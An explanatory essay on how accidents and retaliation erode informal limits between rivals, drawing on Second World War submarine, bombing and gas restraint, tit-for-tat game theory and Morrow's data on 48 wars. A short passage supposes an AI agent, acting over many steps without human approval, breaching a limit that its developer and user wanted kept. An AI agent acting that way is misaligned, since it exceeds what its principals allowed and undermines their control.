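# How accidents and retaliation erode restraint between rivals, from bombing and submarine warfare to AI

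## Informal restraint between rivals and how it can weaken

Rivals sometimes leave a useful weapon or technique unused even though nobody could punish them for using it. Some of these limits last for decades, while others collapse within weeks. A common explanation for such collapses is that an accident provokes retaliation, which then ends all restraint. The Second World War allows an unusually close comparison because Britain and Germany entered it with limits on three forms of warfare, and each limit turned out differently.

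In the 1920s and 1930s, governments singled out submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas as inhumane. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Britain and Germany both wanted the limits to hold, even though they thought all three were militarily significant. They reaffirmed the rules on submarines in the London Protocol of 1936, exchanged pledges not to use gas first, and agreed at the outbreak of war to spare undefended civilians and cities from bombing. By October 1939, about a month into the war, German submarines were largely attacking British shipping without restriction. Restraint in the bombing of cities lasted about a year. Neither country ever used gas against the other.

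Accidents happened in all three areas, so something else must have decided which limits survived. A German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940. In December 1943, a German raid on the Italian port of Bari released American mustard gas, which the Allies had brought so they could retaliate if Germany used gas. Legro points out that the stakes don't explain the difference either, since all three cases belong to the same war.

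### Limits, breaches and escalation

An informal norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that rests on practice and on what each side expects of the other, without an enforceable agreement. The wartime limits were informal norms despite the treaties, because no authority was ready to enforce the treaties once fighting began. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes any understanding about gas as voluntary and reciprocal. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) finds that legal status has made little difference to whether limits last. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement.

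Restraint means not using a capability one has, or not using it in a particular way, when one could gain from doing so. A country without poison gas isn't showing restraint when it doesn't use it. Any claim that a rival held back therefore requires evidence that the weapon looked useful at the time.

Rivals tend to stop at a threshold that both sides can recognise, such as "no gas" or "no bombing of capitals". Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, stress in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that these thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, who may not see the same ones. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

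A breach of a limit is an accident if the responsible leadership neither ordered nor wanted it, even if the person who committed it acted deliberately. RAND counts as accidents both a bomber crew losing its way and soldiers acting against their government's intentions, as in the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in 2003.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict crosses a limit that neither side's leaders set out to cross. It can result from an accident or from a deliberate move whose meaning to the other side nobody foresaw. Legro uses the term for both, but RAND uses it only for such deliberate moves. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army north and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, which it then did. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the advance provoked Beijing by crossing the 38th parallel. Historians had long assumed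 that the provocation was the approach to the Yalu River, much further north on the Chinese border, so even decades afterwards it was hard to say which threshold the advance had crossed.

Retaliation is harm that one side does in response to harm it has received, whether to punish, deter or get even. It often produces escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Norm erosion, by contrast, is a lasting loss of the expectation that a limit will hold. Its signs are more frequent breaches, weaker criticism of them and open attempts to justify them.

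Escalation and the loosening of limits often occur together in wartime, but either can happen without the other, although RAND treats them as equivalent. China's entry into the Korean War brought two more years of attrition, yet the limit against using nuclear weapons held. Limits can also loosen without any fighting. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested that a government could deliberately wear down the distinction between nuclear and other weapons by using nuclear explosives widely to move earth on construction projects. People would gradually stop thinking of nuclear explosives as a separate class, even though nobody had been attacked.

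### Why rivals hold back

Lamberth and Scharre rank fear of retaliation in kind above the other motives for restraint. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the first use of gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. His finding covers violations in general, and a state may respond differently to a breach it believes was a mistake. Still, a government that observes a limit because it fears retaliation will also tend to think that it must retaliate when its rival crosses the line, or lose the threat that keeps the rival in check.

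Leaders also consider the political consequences. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition tried hard to avoid killing civilians. According to Legro, television coverage of their deaths might have increased opposition to the war.

Other weapons go unused because they add little military value. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness" and observe that limits succeed mostly where that value is modest. Most governments have renounced gas, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. The wartime evidence fits this explanation less well, since British officers concluded from tests in December 1939 that gas could be of great value to them.

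Moral beliefs influence restraint alongside these calculations, and they do not correspond very closely to the amount of suffering a weapon causes. Legro notes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, while some on the Allied side still considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

Why rivals hold back affects how much an accident can weaken their restraint. If both sides hold back out of fear, the side hit by an accident may doubt that its rival still keeps the limit, and that doubt may be enough to make it retaliate. If they hold back because the weapon is of little use to them or disgusts them, neither has much to gain from treating an accident as a reason to start using it.

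### Why all-or-nothing lines are easier to keep

Enemies who cannot negotiate still have to settle on the same limit, and Schelling treated this as a problem of making the same guess. In one of his informal experiments, two players commanded opposing armies on a map and could not communicate. Each had to choose a line for the troops to occupy, and wanted as much land as possible without a battle. The armies fought if the lines overlapped, and a wide gap also made a clash inevitable, so the players kept the peace only if their lines matched. Close to two thirds of the players drew their line along a river that crossed the map, and the 15 who ignored it drew 14 different lines. The river attracted players because it was the one place where each could expect the other to stop, and could expect the other to expect the same, which had little to do with fairness.

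Schelling concluded that unspoken agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives nobody a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. A bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can make a stand there, but one who retreats to 49 has no obvious place to stop, and the opponent will expect further retreat. "No gas" is a similarly obvious limit, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule that allowed gas only to defenders, or only against soldiers, might have made sense and might even have been more impartial, but neither side could have counted on the other to choose the same rule.

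The limited record of the two world wars is consistent with this. The pledge on gas between Britain and Germany ruled out any first use, but the submarine rules let a captain sink a merchant ship if he first provided for the safety of the people aboard, and the understanding on bombing depended on which places counted as undefended. An earlier ban on gas, made before the First World War, covered only gas released by projectiles. In its first large-scale gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed.

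Lamberth and Scharre conclude more generally that, in wartime, states have complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit some uses. They acknowledge the elaborate arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as exceptions, but those treaties needed only two parties and limited what each built in peacetime, not what it did in battle. There are too few cases to tell whether the simplicity of a complete ban explains the difference in compliance. Legro explains much the same pattern by the fact that gas did not suit the way either the British or the German army preferred to fight.

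Simple lines have a weakness too, because any breach is conspicuous. Schelling expected that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might remove the main inhibition on using them in the next one. He also thought that enemies may keep to a rule because, once they have broken it, they cannot be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from widening.

### From accident to collapse

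The fear is that an accident will breach the limit, the injured side will retaliate, and both sides will then treat the limit as gone. Lamberth and Scharre describe the events of 1940 this way, from the stray bombs on London through a British raid on Berlin to the German bombing campaign known as the Blitz.

The sequence can stop before anyone retaliates. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and did not respond with gas. According to Legro, the assumption was correct but based on thin evidence.

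A limit can also survive retaliation, and Schelling thought that much depended on the form the retaliation took. If a state retaliates in the same place as the original breach, the other side gets some idea of where the new limit lies, but it has less to go on if the state retaliates at a place and by a method of its own choosing. Schelling also gave a reason why a state might retaliate for a breach that had done it little harm. If one side used nuclear weapons in a small war, he argued, the two sides would be fighting over both the original objective and the role of nuclear weapons in this war and later ones. A side that did not respond to the first use might seem to accept the inferior position in the contest over that role.

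In other cases, the limit may collapse before any retaliation begins. After Germany introduced gas in the First World War, the Allies made similar attacks, and RAND judges that neither side saw these as significant additional escalation. A harder problem in learning from such episodes is that a government that already wants to abandon a limit can use an accident as a pretext. Historians will then find the same sequence of accident, retaliation and collapse as if the accident had been the cause.

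Four explanations disagree about which link does the work:

- Retaliation destroys restraint, because a rival that cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate attack strikes back, and each reply gives the other side grounds for the next.
- Organisations decide whether an accident matters, because a military service that favours the forbidden weapon will press for a reply while one that dislikes the weapon will let the incident pass.
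- Cost brings limits down, because a side abandons a rule once keeping it becomes too expensive, and the accident supplies at most the occasion.
- Rivals usually contain accidents through explanation, silence or a limited reply, so the sequence rarely runs to its end without some further cause.

The same disagreement bears on artificial intelligence. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Since no person approves each step, an agent can breach a limit that its developer and user both wanted to keep. An offensive AI capability is an AI system's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in others' systems, or to direct force against them.

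Neither allows a limit as simple as "no gas". Lamberth and Scharre liken a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", and they point out that the parties might not agree on which technologies count as AI. They consider bans on particular uses more workable, if states can agree on what the ban covers and check that others comply. One model is the treaty rule against lasers designed to blind people, which restricts the weapon's purpose rather than its power. The purpose of software is harder to see from outside, because a defender looking for flaws to repair may run the same search as an attacker looking for flaws to exploit.

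## The view that accidents and retaliation destroy restraint

Political scientists use the word reciprocity for restraint that depends on each side expecting the other to respond in kind. If nothing else supports a limit, a breach that looks deliberate removes the victim's reason to hold back.

During the Pacific War, Japanese soldiers sometimes pretended to surrender to draw Americans into the open and kill them, as Morrow (2009) recounts in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. Because accepting a surrender had become dangerous, American soldiers and marines began to ignore white flags and stopped taking Japanese prisoners. As a result, Japanese soldiers who genuinely wanted to surrender were killed.

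Those breaches were deliberate, but an accident can have the same effect, because the victim sees the damage and has to guess the intention. Morrow remarks that targeting mistakes rarely look accidental to the people they hit. If the victim's government strikes back, the rival's leaders, who didn't order the breach, may see the strike as unprovoked and retaliate. If it does nothing, the rival's commanders have little reason to discipline their troops, and another breach becomes more likely. On this view, two governments could destroy a limit they both want to keep, even if each follows a sensible rule.

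### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Game theorists study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals each choose every month, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a limit or break it. If both keep it, each scores 3. If both break it, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, that side scores 5 and the other 0. In any month, a side scores more by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does, but both sides do better over time if both keep it.

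Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) revisits the second of these. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes will keep a limit forever.

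If one side, A, breaks the limit by mistake, A scores 5 and B scores 0. The next month, B copies A's breach while A copies B's restraint, so the scores are reversed. They keep switching roles each month, although after the first mistake each side breaks the limit only in reply to a breach. Each side therefore averages 2.5 a month instead of 3.

The long-run result is worse if mistakes keep happening, however rarely. A second mistake can end the alternation in two ways. If the side due to keep the limit breaks it, both sides are in breach and keep copying each other. If the side due to retaliate holds back, both return to restraint. These two mistakes are equally likely, and a single mistake during mutual restraint or mutual breach restarts the alternation. The rivals therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual restraint and a quarter in mutual breach.

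Each of the four possible outcomes therefore takes up a quarter of all months, and the average score is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) gives a general method for such calculations, which treats the four outcomes as states and solves for the share of time spent in each. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose at random would get the same average score. The average is the same for any small error rate, because a lower rate only means that the rivals take longer to reach it.

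That time could still matter a great deal to a government. If each side errs in 1 per cent of months, the chance that neither errs in a given month is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The chance of a breach is therefore 0.0199 a month, and the first breach comes after about 50 months on average. If neither side ever forgives, restraint ends there, and half of all such arrangements fail within 35 months. Tit-for-tat players can return to mutual restraint only through further mistakes, which takes about 150 months on average. Limits with more parties fail much sooner. If there are ten parties and any single breach ends restraint, it would last between ten and eleven months on average.

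All this assumes that both sides move at once. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that when players take turns, one mistake between two tit-for-tat players leads to continuous breaches until another mistake occurs. Each side's score then falls to 1 rather than 2.5. Retaliation in war usually follows the breach it answers, so the turn-taking version may be closer to what rivals face.

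### How much forgiveness a rival can afford

One remedy is to let some breaches pass at random. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed a version of this strategy, generous tit-for-tat, in the early 1990s. The rate of forgiveness must be high enough to stop the cycle without encouraging deliberate breaches. A rival who breaks the limit once and then goes back to keeping it scores 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 points. If the victim retaliates the next month, the rival scores 0 instead of 3 and loses 3 points. With a forgiveness rate of *g*, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*). The rival gains nothing overall as long as that loss is at least 2, so the highest safe value of *g* is one third.

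This repairs most of the damage. After a mistake, two players who forgive a third of breaches will retaliate twice between them on average before restraint returns. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they keep mutual restraint in about 94 per cent of months and score about 2.97, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat. Errors slightly lower the ceiling on forgiveness. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a similar ceiling for players who take turns. With the same ratio of gain to loss, an error rate of 1 per cent reduces that ceiling from 33 to 32 per cent. The same analysis implies that no strategy in which each move depends only on the previous round can sustain cooperation once errors affect more than about one move in six.

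Another remedy is contrition. A player of contrite tit-for-tat who breaks the limit by mistake accepts one act of retaliation without replying. A's mistake gives A 5 points and B 0, B's retaliation reverses the scores, and then both keep the limit again. Over those two months, each side scores one point less than it would have if both had kept the limit. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly, without the risk of exploitation.

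Contrition, unlike generosity, requires both sides to agree on who broke the limit first. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this requirement as public information about each player's standing. If B wrongly believes that A committed a breach, A has nothing to be contrite about and will treat B's reply as an attack. Contrition therefore helps when a bomber loses its way and its government admits it, but much less when the attacker's identity is disputed. Agreed procedures for reporting accidents are partly meant to supply the missing information.

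More forgiving rules recover from mistakes, but rivals can exploit them. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row, so a single mistake does no lasting damage. But a rival can then break the limit every other month without provoking retaliation, averaging 4 points to its victim's 1.5. Wu and Axelrod also tested a strategy called Pavlov, which switches its choice after a low score. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake after one month of mutual breach. But against a rival that always breaks the limit, Pavlov returns to restraint every second month, so the rival averages 3 points, as much as it would have earned by cooperating. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust.

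### Why replies in kind can grow

Tit-for-tat also assumes that a side can return exactly what it received. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, tested whether six pairs of people could do this. Each participant rested a left index finger under a device that measured force. A motor first pressed on one participant's finger with 0.25 newtons, and the two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers. The researchers told each participant to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn, which over eight turns multiplies the starting force by about thirteen.

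A second experiment with 12 people suggested the cause. Participants pressed too hard when they tried to reproduce a force they had just felt by pushing directly on their own finger, but they matched it much more accurately when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues infer that the brain predicts the sensations caused by the body's own movements and reduces them, in this case by about half. Both people in an escalating exchange may therefore sincerely say that the other hit harder.

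The mechanism in the experiment lies in the sense of touch, and governments don't feel the bombs they drop. A modern weapon is arguably closer to the joystick, with which the error largely disappeared. The arithmetic still applies to states, however. If both sides overestimate what they have suffered relative to what they inflict, for whatever reason, retaliation will grow even when each side tries to match exactly what it received. With an error as large as the one in the experiment, each side would have to aim at less than 72 per cent of what it had received for the exchange to die down.

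### What 48 wars show about reciprocity

Morrow's data on the 48 wars of 1900 to 1991 provide a broader test of whether breaches lead to further breaches. Morrow and his assistants divided each war into pairs of enemies and assessed how each side had treated the other under nine kinds of rule. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. The researchers graded how serious and frequent the violations were, whether the leadership had ordered them, how clearly illegal they were, and how good the evidence was (Morrow and Jo 2006).

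Morrow then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance, leaving out the rule on declaring war, which the other side cannot answer in kind. In the 947 cases with evidence, the side being assessed complied fully in 41 per cent, largely in 32 per cent and poorly in 21 per cent, and effectively ignored the rule in the remaining 6 per cent.

Enemies tended to behave alike. They had the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of comparisons and were more than one level apart in only 7 per cent. Some of this similarity may arise because a bitter war makes both sides more brutal, without either copying the other. Morrow still found reciprocity after allowing for the intensity of the fighting and using a statistical technique to separate each side's influence on the other. The enemy's conduct was among the strongest influences on compliance, roughly as important as the type of rule.

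The other side's violations also came quickly. Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, the other had a more than 40 per cent chance of committing its own the next day, and about a 95 per cent chance of doing so within a month. By comparison, the chance of a violation in the first month of a war was about 15 per cent. Morrow cautions that the dates cannot show whether the second violation was meant as retaliation or how large it was.

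A simple count gives a less dramatic picture. Each pair in the following table is two enemies in one war. The last column gives the share of broken rules that both sides broke.

| Rule, from best to worst compliance | Pairs | At least one side broke it | Both sides broke it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 | 71% |
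| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Enemy wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 | 78% |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 | 90% |

Overall, both sides broke the rule in 70 per cent of the pairs where either did. That is well below the "almost always" in Lamberth and Scharre's summary of Morrow's work. For gas, bombing and war at sea, the share is under half. It is higher for prisoners and civilians, partly because of how Morrow filled gaps in the record. Where there was no evidence about one side, he assumed that it had committed some violations against prisoners and civilians, but none at sea or with gas. He made no such assumption about bombing, and most violations there were still one-sided. Some of the victims had few aircraft to retaliate with.

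### Rules that are easy to break by accident

Lamberth and Scharre infer from the history of arms control that rules are harder to keep when forces can easily break them by accident, because states don't fully control their own troops. Their example is the accidental bombing of London in 1940. Morrow reaches a similar conclusion from the order of the rules in the table. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas any armed soldier can kill a civilian or a prisoner. The rules for ships and aircraft fall in between, because mainly officers and pilots have the opportunity to break them.

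The pattern fits the inference, although gas is weaker evidence than it appears. Morrow counted states as complying if he found no reports that they had used gas, and he assumed that any state could have made some even if it had none. Many of those states may have been unable to use gas, so their compliance may not show restraint. The rules also differ in other ways, including the military value of breaking them, so the scope for unauthorised acts may not explain the ranking.

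If rivals retaliated only against breaches that looked like policy, they should have responded less to crimes that soldiers committed against orders. Morrow found no significant difference, and if anything the response to individual crimes was stronger. Perhaps the victims couldn't tell the two apart, as someone who holds the reciprocity view would fear. Or, as Morrow suggests, retaliation may be more useful against individual crimes because it may persuade a government to discipline its troops, while a government that has chosen to break the rule is unlikely to change its mind. If so, some of the retaliation was an attempt to save the rule. His categories also rest on what historians later established, which may differ from what the victims believed at the time.

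*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. In the 2009 analysis, democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of any group. Bombing accounts for about a third of their additional violations, because no treaty on it ever came into force and democracies carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns. When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct, whatever its form of government.

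These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that legal status makes little difference. They are also discouraging for informal norms, since Morrow finds no sign that democracies observe general standards of conduct out of moral conviction when no treaty binds them. Expecting reciprocity may still influence their citizens. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to comply.

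The treatment of prisoners of war shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of reciprocity. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the same treaties and expected each other to observe them, while the Soviet Union had not ratified them. Reciprocity could explain the difference, but so could Nazi racial ideology, because of which Germany would have treated Soviet prisoners brutally whatever Moscow had signed.

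### How well the model fits real rivals

In the game, each player can hurt the other as much as it has been hurt. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate when Italy bombed its civilians in the war of 1935–36. In the game's terms, Italy could score 5 every month and had no reason to wait for an accident. In most of Morrow's cases where one side complied while the other committed frequent and serious violations, the compliant side had little ability to retaliate. A side that could have retaliated chose not to in only a handful of cases, which concerned the treatment of enemy wounded. But relative power had no substantial effect across the data as a whole, so an imbalance of power does not always destroy a limit.

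The game also leaves out third parties. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* examines wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and finds that states which had ratified the relevant conventions were more likely to spare civilians if they had strong democratic allies and trading partners. Such partners can withhold aid or trade, so a state that breaks a rule may lose these even if its victim does nothing. A victim that wants to keep its own partners also has a reason not to retaliate.

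Both players also know the payoffs, and the safe amount of forgiveness depends on them. If the score for breaking the limit alone rises from 5 to 5.5, the ceiling on forgiveness falls from a third to a sixth. At 6 it falls to zero, because a player gains as much from a lone breach as it loses from the retaliation. A government that doesn't know how much its rival would gain from a breach can't tell whether its own patience is prudent or encourages one. This is a serious problem for new technologies, whose military value may be unclear even to the states that own them.

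Players in the game can only commit a full breach or none, so every reply is as large as the act that provoked it. Real governments can retaliate on a smaller scale, and Morrow found that replies generally did not match the violations before them. He concludes that reciprocity in the laws of war "is not a tit-for-tat process". If each reply were 80 per cent as large as the last act, the tenth would be about a tenth of the original breach, and the exchange would fade even if neither side let a breach go unanswered. Morrow also found little sign that states answered violations of one rule by violating another, which is consistent with the limit on gas surviving after the limit on bombing had gone.

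Finally, the players want to cooperate throughout, and only mistakes stop them. If accidents arrived at a steady rate and caused the first breaches, the risk of a first breach would stay about the same from month to month. In Morrow's data, that risk was highest on the first day of a war, fell by more than half within a month and was down to an eighth of its initial level after a year. Accidents could produce this pattern if some pairs of enemies were much more accident-prone than others and had their first breach early, or if inexperienced troops made more mistakes at the start.

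According to Morrow, states that see an advantage in breaking a rule do so as soon as they can. He examined 17 cases in which a side committed serious violations much earlier than his model predicted, and judged that in at least 11 of them breaking the rule favoured that side even if the victim replied in kind. In 1914, for example, France interned 45,000 German and Austrian civilians, when far fewer French citizens were living in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Germany interned French civilians only after its public learned of the French policy. A state that benefits even after retaliation is better off when both sides break the rule than when both keep it. It is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither forgiveness nor contrition by its rival would make it keep the rule.

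## The view that organisations choose which accidents to answer

Models such as the prisoner's dilemma take each side's preferences as given. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) examines where those preferences come from. Britain and Germany could signal and make promises about submarines, bombing and gas equally well. Since only some of the limits held, Legro argues that the governments must have kept wanting those and stopped wanting the others. He attributes the difference to the armed services' beliefs about the right way to fight.

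He calls these beliefs organisational culture, a term from business research into why Japanese firms did better than Western firms with similar formal structures. A service passes on its culture mainly by promoting people who share it. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in the 1920s, was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. A service also gives money and attention to its favoured method, so that method comes to look more workable than the neglected ones.

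Culture matters most after an accident, when ministers have little time and poor information and depend on the service to tell them what happened and how they could respond. Legro expects a service that favours the forbidden method to play up the enemy's hostility, encourage publicity and stress the advantages of retaliating. He expects a service that dislikes the method to hold back inflammatory reports, accept without proof that the enemy made a mistake and try to reassure the other side.

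Training may also influence which accidents happen. German submarine crews trained to attack merchant shipping, and one of them sank the *Athenia*. British crews trained to attack warships and other submarines, and a week later, in their first accident, one of them sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*.

### Four theories and seven cases

Legro compares his theory with three older ones. One is based on friction, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the way chance upsets plans in war. During the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, one helicopter came down because a crew member had left a flak jacket or bag over a cooling unit. Nobody can predict such details, but the theory implies that unintended escalation is most likely where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.

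The security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. It is most dangerous when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a side that waits may lose its weapons. In 1890, American soldiers were searching a Sioux village at Wounded Knee, with both sides gripping their rifles. One rifle went off by accident, and general shooting followed.

Traditional organisation theory holds that armed forces everywhere want autonomy and resources, prefer to attack, and resent restrictions. It therefore predicts that they will tend to escalate with any weapon they have routines for using. Legro's cultural theory instead predicts that similar organisations will behave differently if their beliefs differ.

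The table gives Legro's scoring. "Yes" means that a theory predicts an accident or escalation, and the last column gives the actual outcome.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Organisational culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine spares the German liner *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
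| German submarine sinks the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and the bombing of cities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany and the bombing of cities | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany and gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture matches the outcome in all seven rows, traditional organisation theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each. This is less decisive than it looks because the table combines answers to two questions. The submarine rows are mainly about whether an accident happened, while the others are about whether a government escalated after one. The sinking of the *Oxley* also didn't breach a limit, since no rule protected submarines.

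Traditional organisation theory, as Legro presents it, always predicts escalation, so culture predicts better only in the four rows where restraint held, two of which concern gas. The score for the security dilemma also depends heavily on gas. Legro reasons that gas worked best as a surprise, so each side should have been ready to use it first. But he also notes that gas was useful in defence, and that a side would not lose its gas by waiting to use it. If those facts matter more, the security dilemma predicts restraint with gas, and its score rises from two to four.

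### Why the services disliked gas

Many British army officers had come to dislike gas during the First World War. According to Legro, they resented the interference of civilian chemists and the privileges of the special gas companies. The army was made up of traditional regiments that looked down on technical officers, and gas was a technical weapon. The army put the Director of Artillery in charge of gas, but artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than their equipment.

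Gas suited the RAF better, since aircraft could drop it on cities. But the RAF did not want gas to take money or bomber space away from explosives and incendiaries. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command, drafted an article recommending that Britain attack Germany with mustard gas. The chiefs of staff made him delete the passage.

The German army planned to win by speed and encirclement. Gas would have slowed its troops and clogged its supply lines with special equipment. Using gas also required central control, but the army let commanders on the spot make many decisions.

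### The accidents with gas

After the Polish mustard gas attack at Jaslo in September 1939, the German Foreign Ministry wanted to use it for propaganda, but General Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, stopped the ministry. Legro infers that Halder feared publicity would start a gas war. Hermann Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, later said the conclusion that Poland's high command had not ordered the attack was "a great relief to us".

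Halder's decision fits the cultural theory well, because a soldier restrained civilians who wanted to exploit a breach. But the army's fear of retaliation, or its belief that gas was of little use, would also explain it. Germany had just exchanged pledges on gas with Britain, and its troops were advancing too fast in Poland to gain much from a weapon that would slow them down.

In July 1941, a month into the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Soviet government announced that it had captured a German manual on the offensive use of gas. It took the manual as a sign that Germany was about to begin gas warfare. The official German news agency quickly replied that the manual was for training, which the Geneva Protocol allowed, and warned that Germany would respond if the Soviet Union used the discovery as an excuse to use gas itself.

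That summer German commanders also received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, one by a bomber, two by artillery and two by armoured vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The military leadership decided that it lacked objective evidence, conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen, and dropped the matter. Many governments have accused an enemy on less evidence, so the high standard of proof suggests that the leadership did not want to find a breach.

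The British military showed a similar reluctance. In late 1940 its commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and proposed threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and feared that an empty one would encourage Germany. It instructed that nobody should publicise the use of gas if Italy went ahead.

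In 1942 Stalin, who feared a German gas attack, asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The British chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. The promise made Britain's restraint depend on a Soviet report of an incident that might have been an accident or might not have happened.

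### Bari, December 1943

The American ship *John Harvey* reached the Italian port of Bari on 28 November 1943 with 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Few people knew about the cargo, so the port gave the ship no priority for unloading. It was still waiting when German bombers attacked on the evening of 2 December. According to the US Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), burning debris rather than a direct hit set the ship on fire, and it exploded, killing everyone on board.

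Mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming. Hospital staff did not know what they were treating. The Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* (1946) describes how they wrapped many survivors in blankets and left them in their oily clothes for 12 to 24 hours. The first deaths from the gas came 18 hours after exposure.

Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died at Bari, as well as soldiers, many from contaminated water and air. Other accounts do not support that figure. The Military Health System counts 628 mustard gas casualties among military personnel and merchant seamen, of whom 69 died within two weeks. It also estimates that the raid caused about 1,000 civilian casualties, but this includes the injured. The Naval Historical Society of Australia counts 617 gas casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, including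 about 100 deaths, and estimates that the gas also affected 1,000 civilians. Nobody recorded how many of those civilians died from the gas. Legro may have mistaken an estimate of casualties for a number of deaths.

Stewart Alexander, an American medical officer, established that mustard gas was the cause. Churchill replied that Alexander must have been mistaken. According to Undark's (2020) review of Jennet Conant's book on the disaster, Churchill knew the truth but feared that admitting it would give Germany an excuse to use gas on England. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, supported the denial. The Military Health System instead says that Churchill wanted to deny Germany a propaganda victory. It adds that the secrecy may have led to deaths, because civilians who had breathed the gas did not know they needed treatment.

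The Allies censored mail from military bases and allowed doctors to describe the wounds only in general terms. When the secret seemed likely to come out, British and American commanders prepared a statement saying they would use gas only if the enemy used it first. A writer in American Heritage recalls that most of the records were still classified in the late 1950s.

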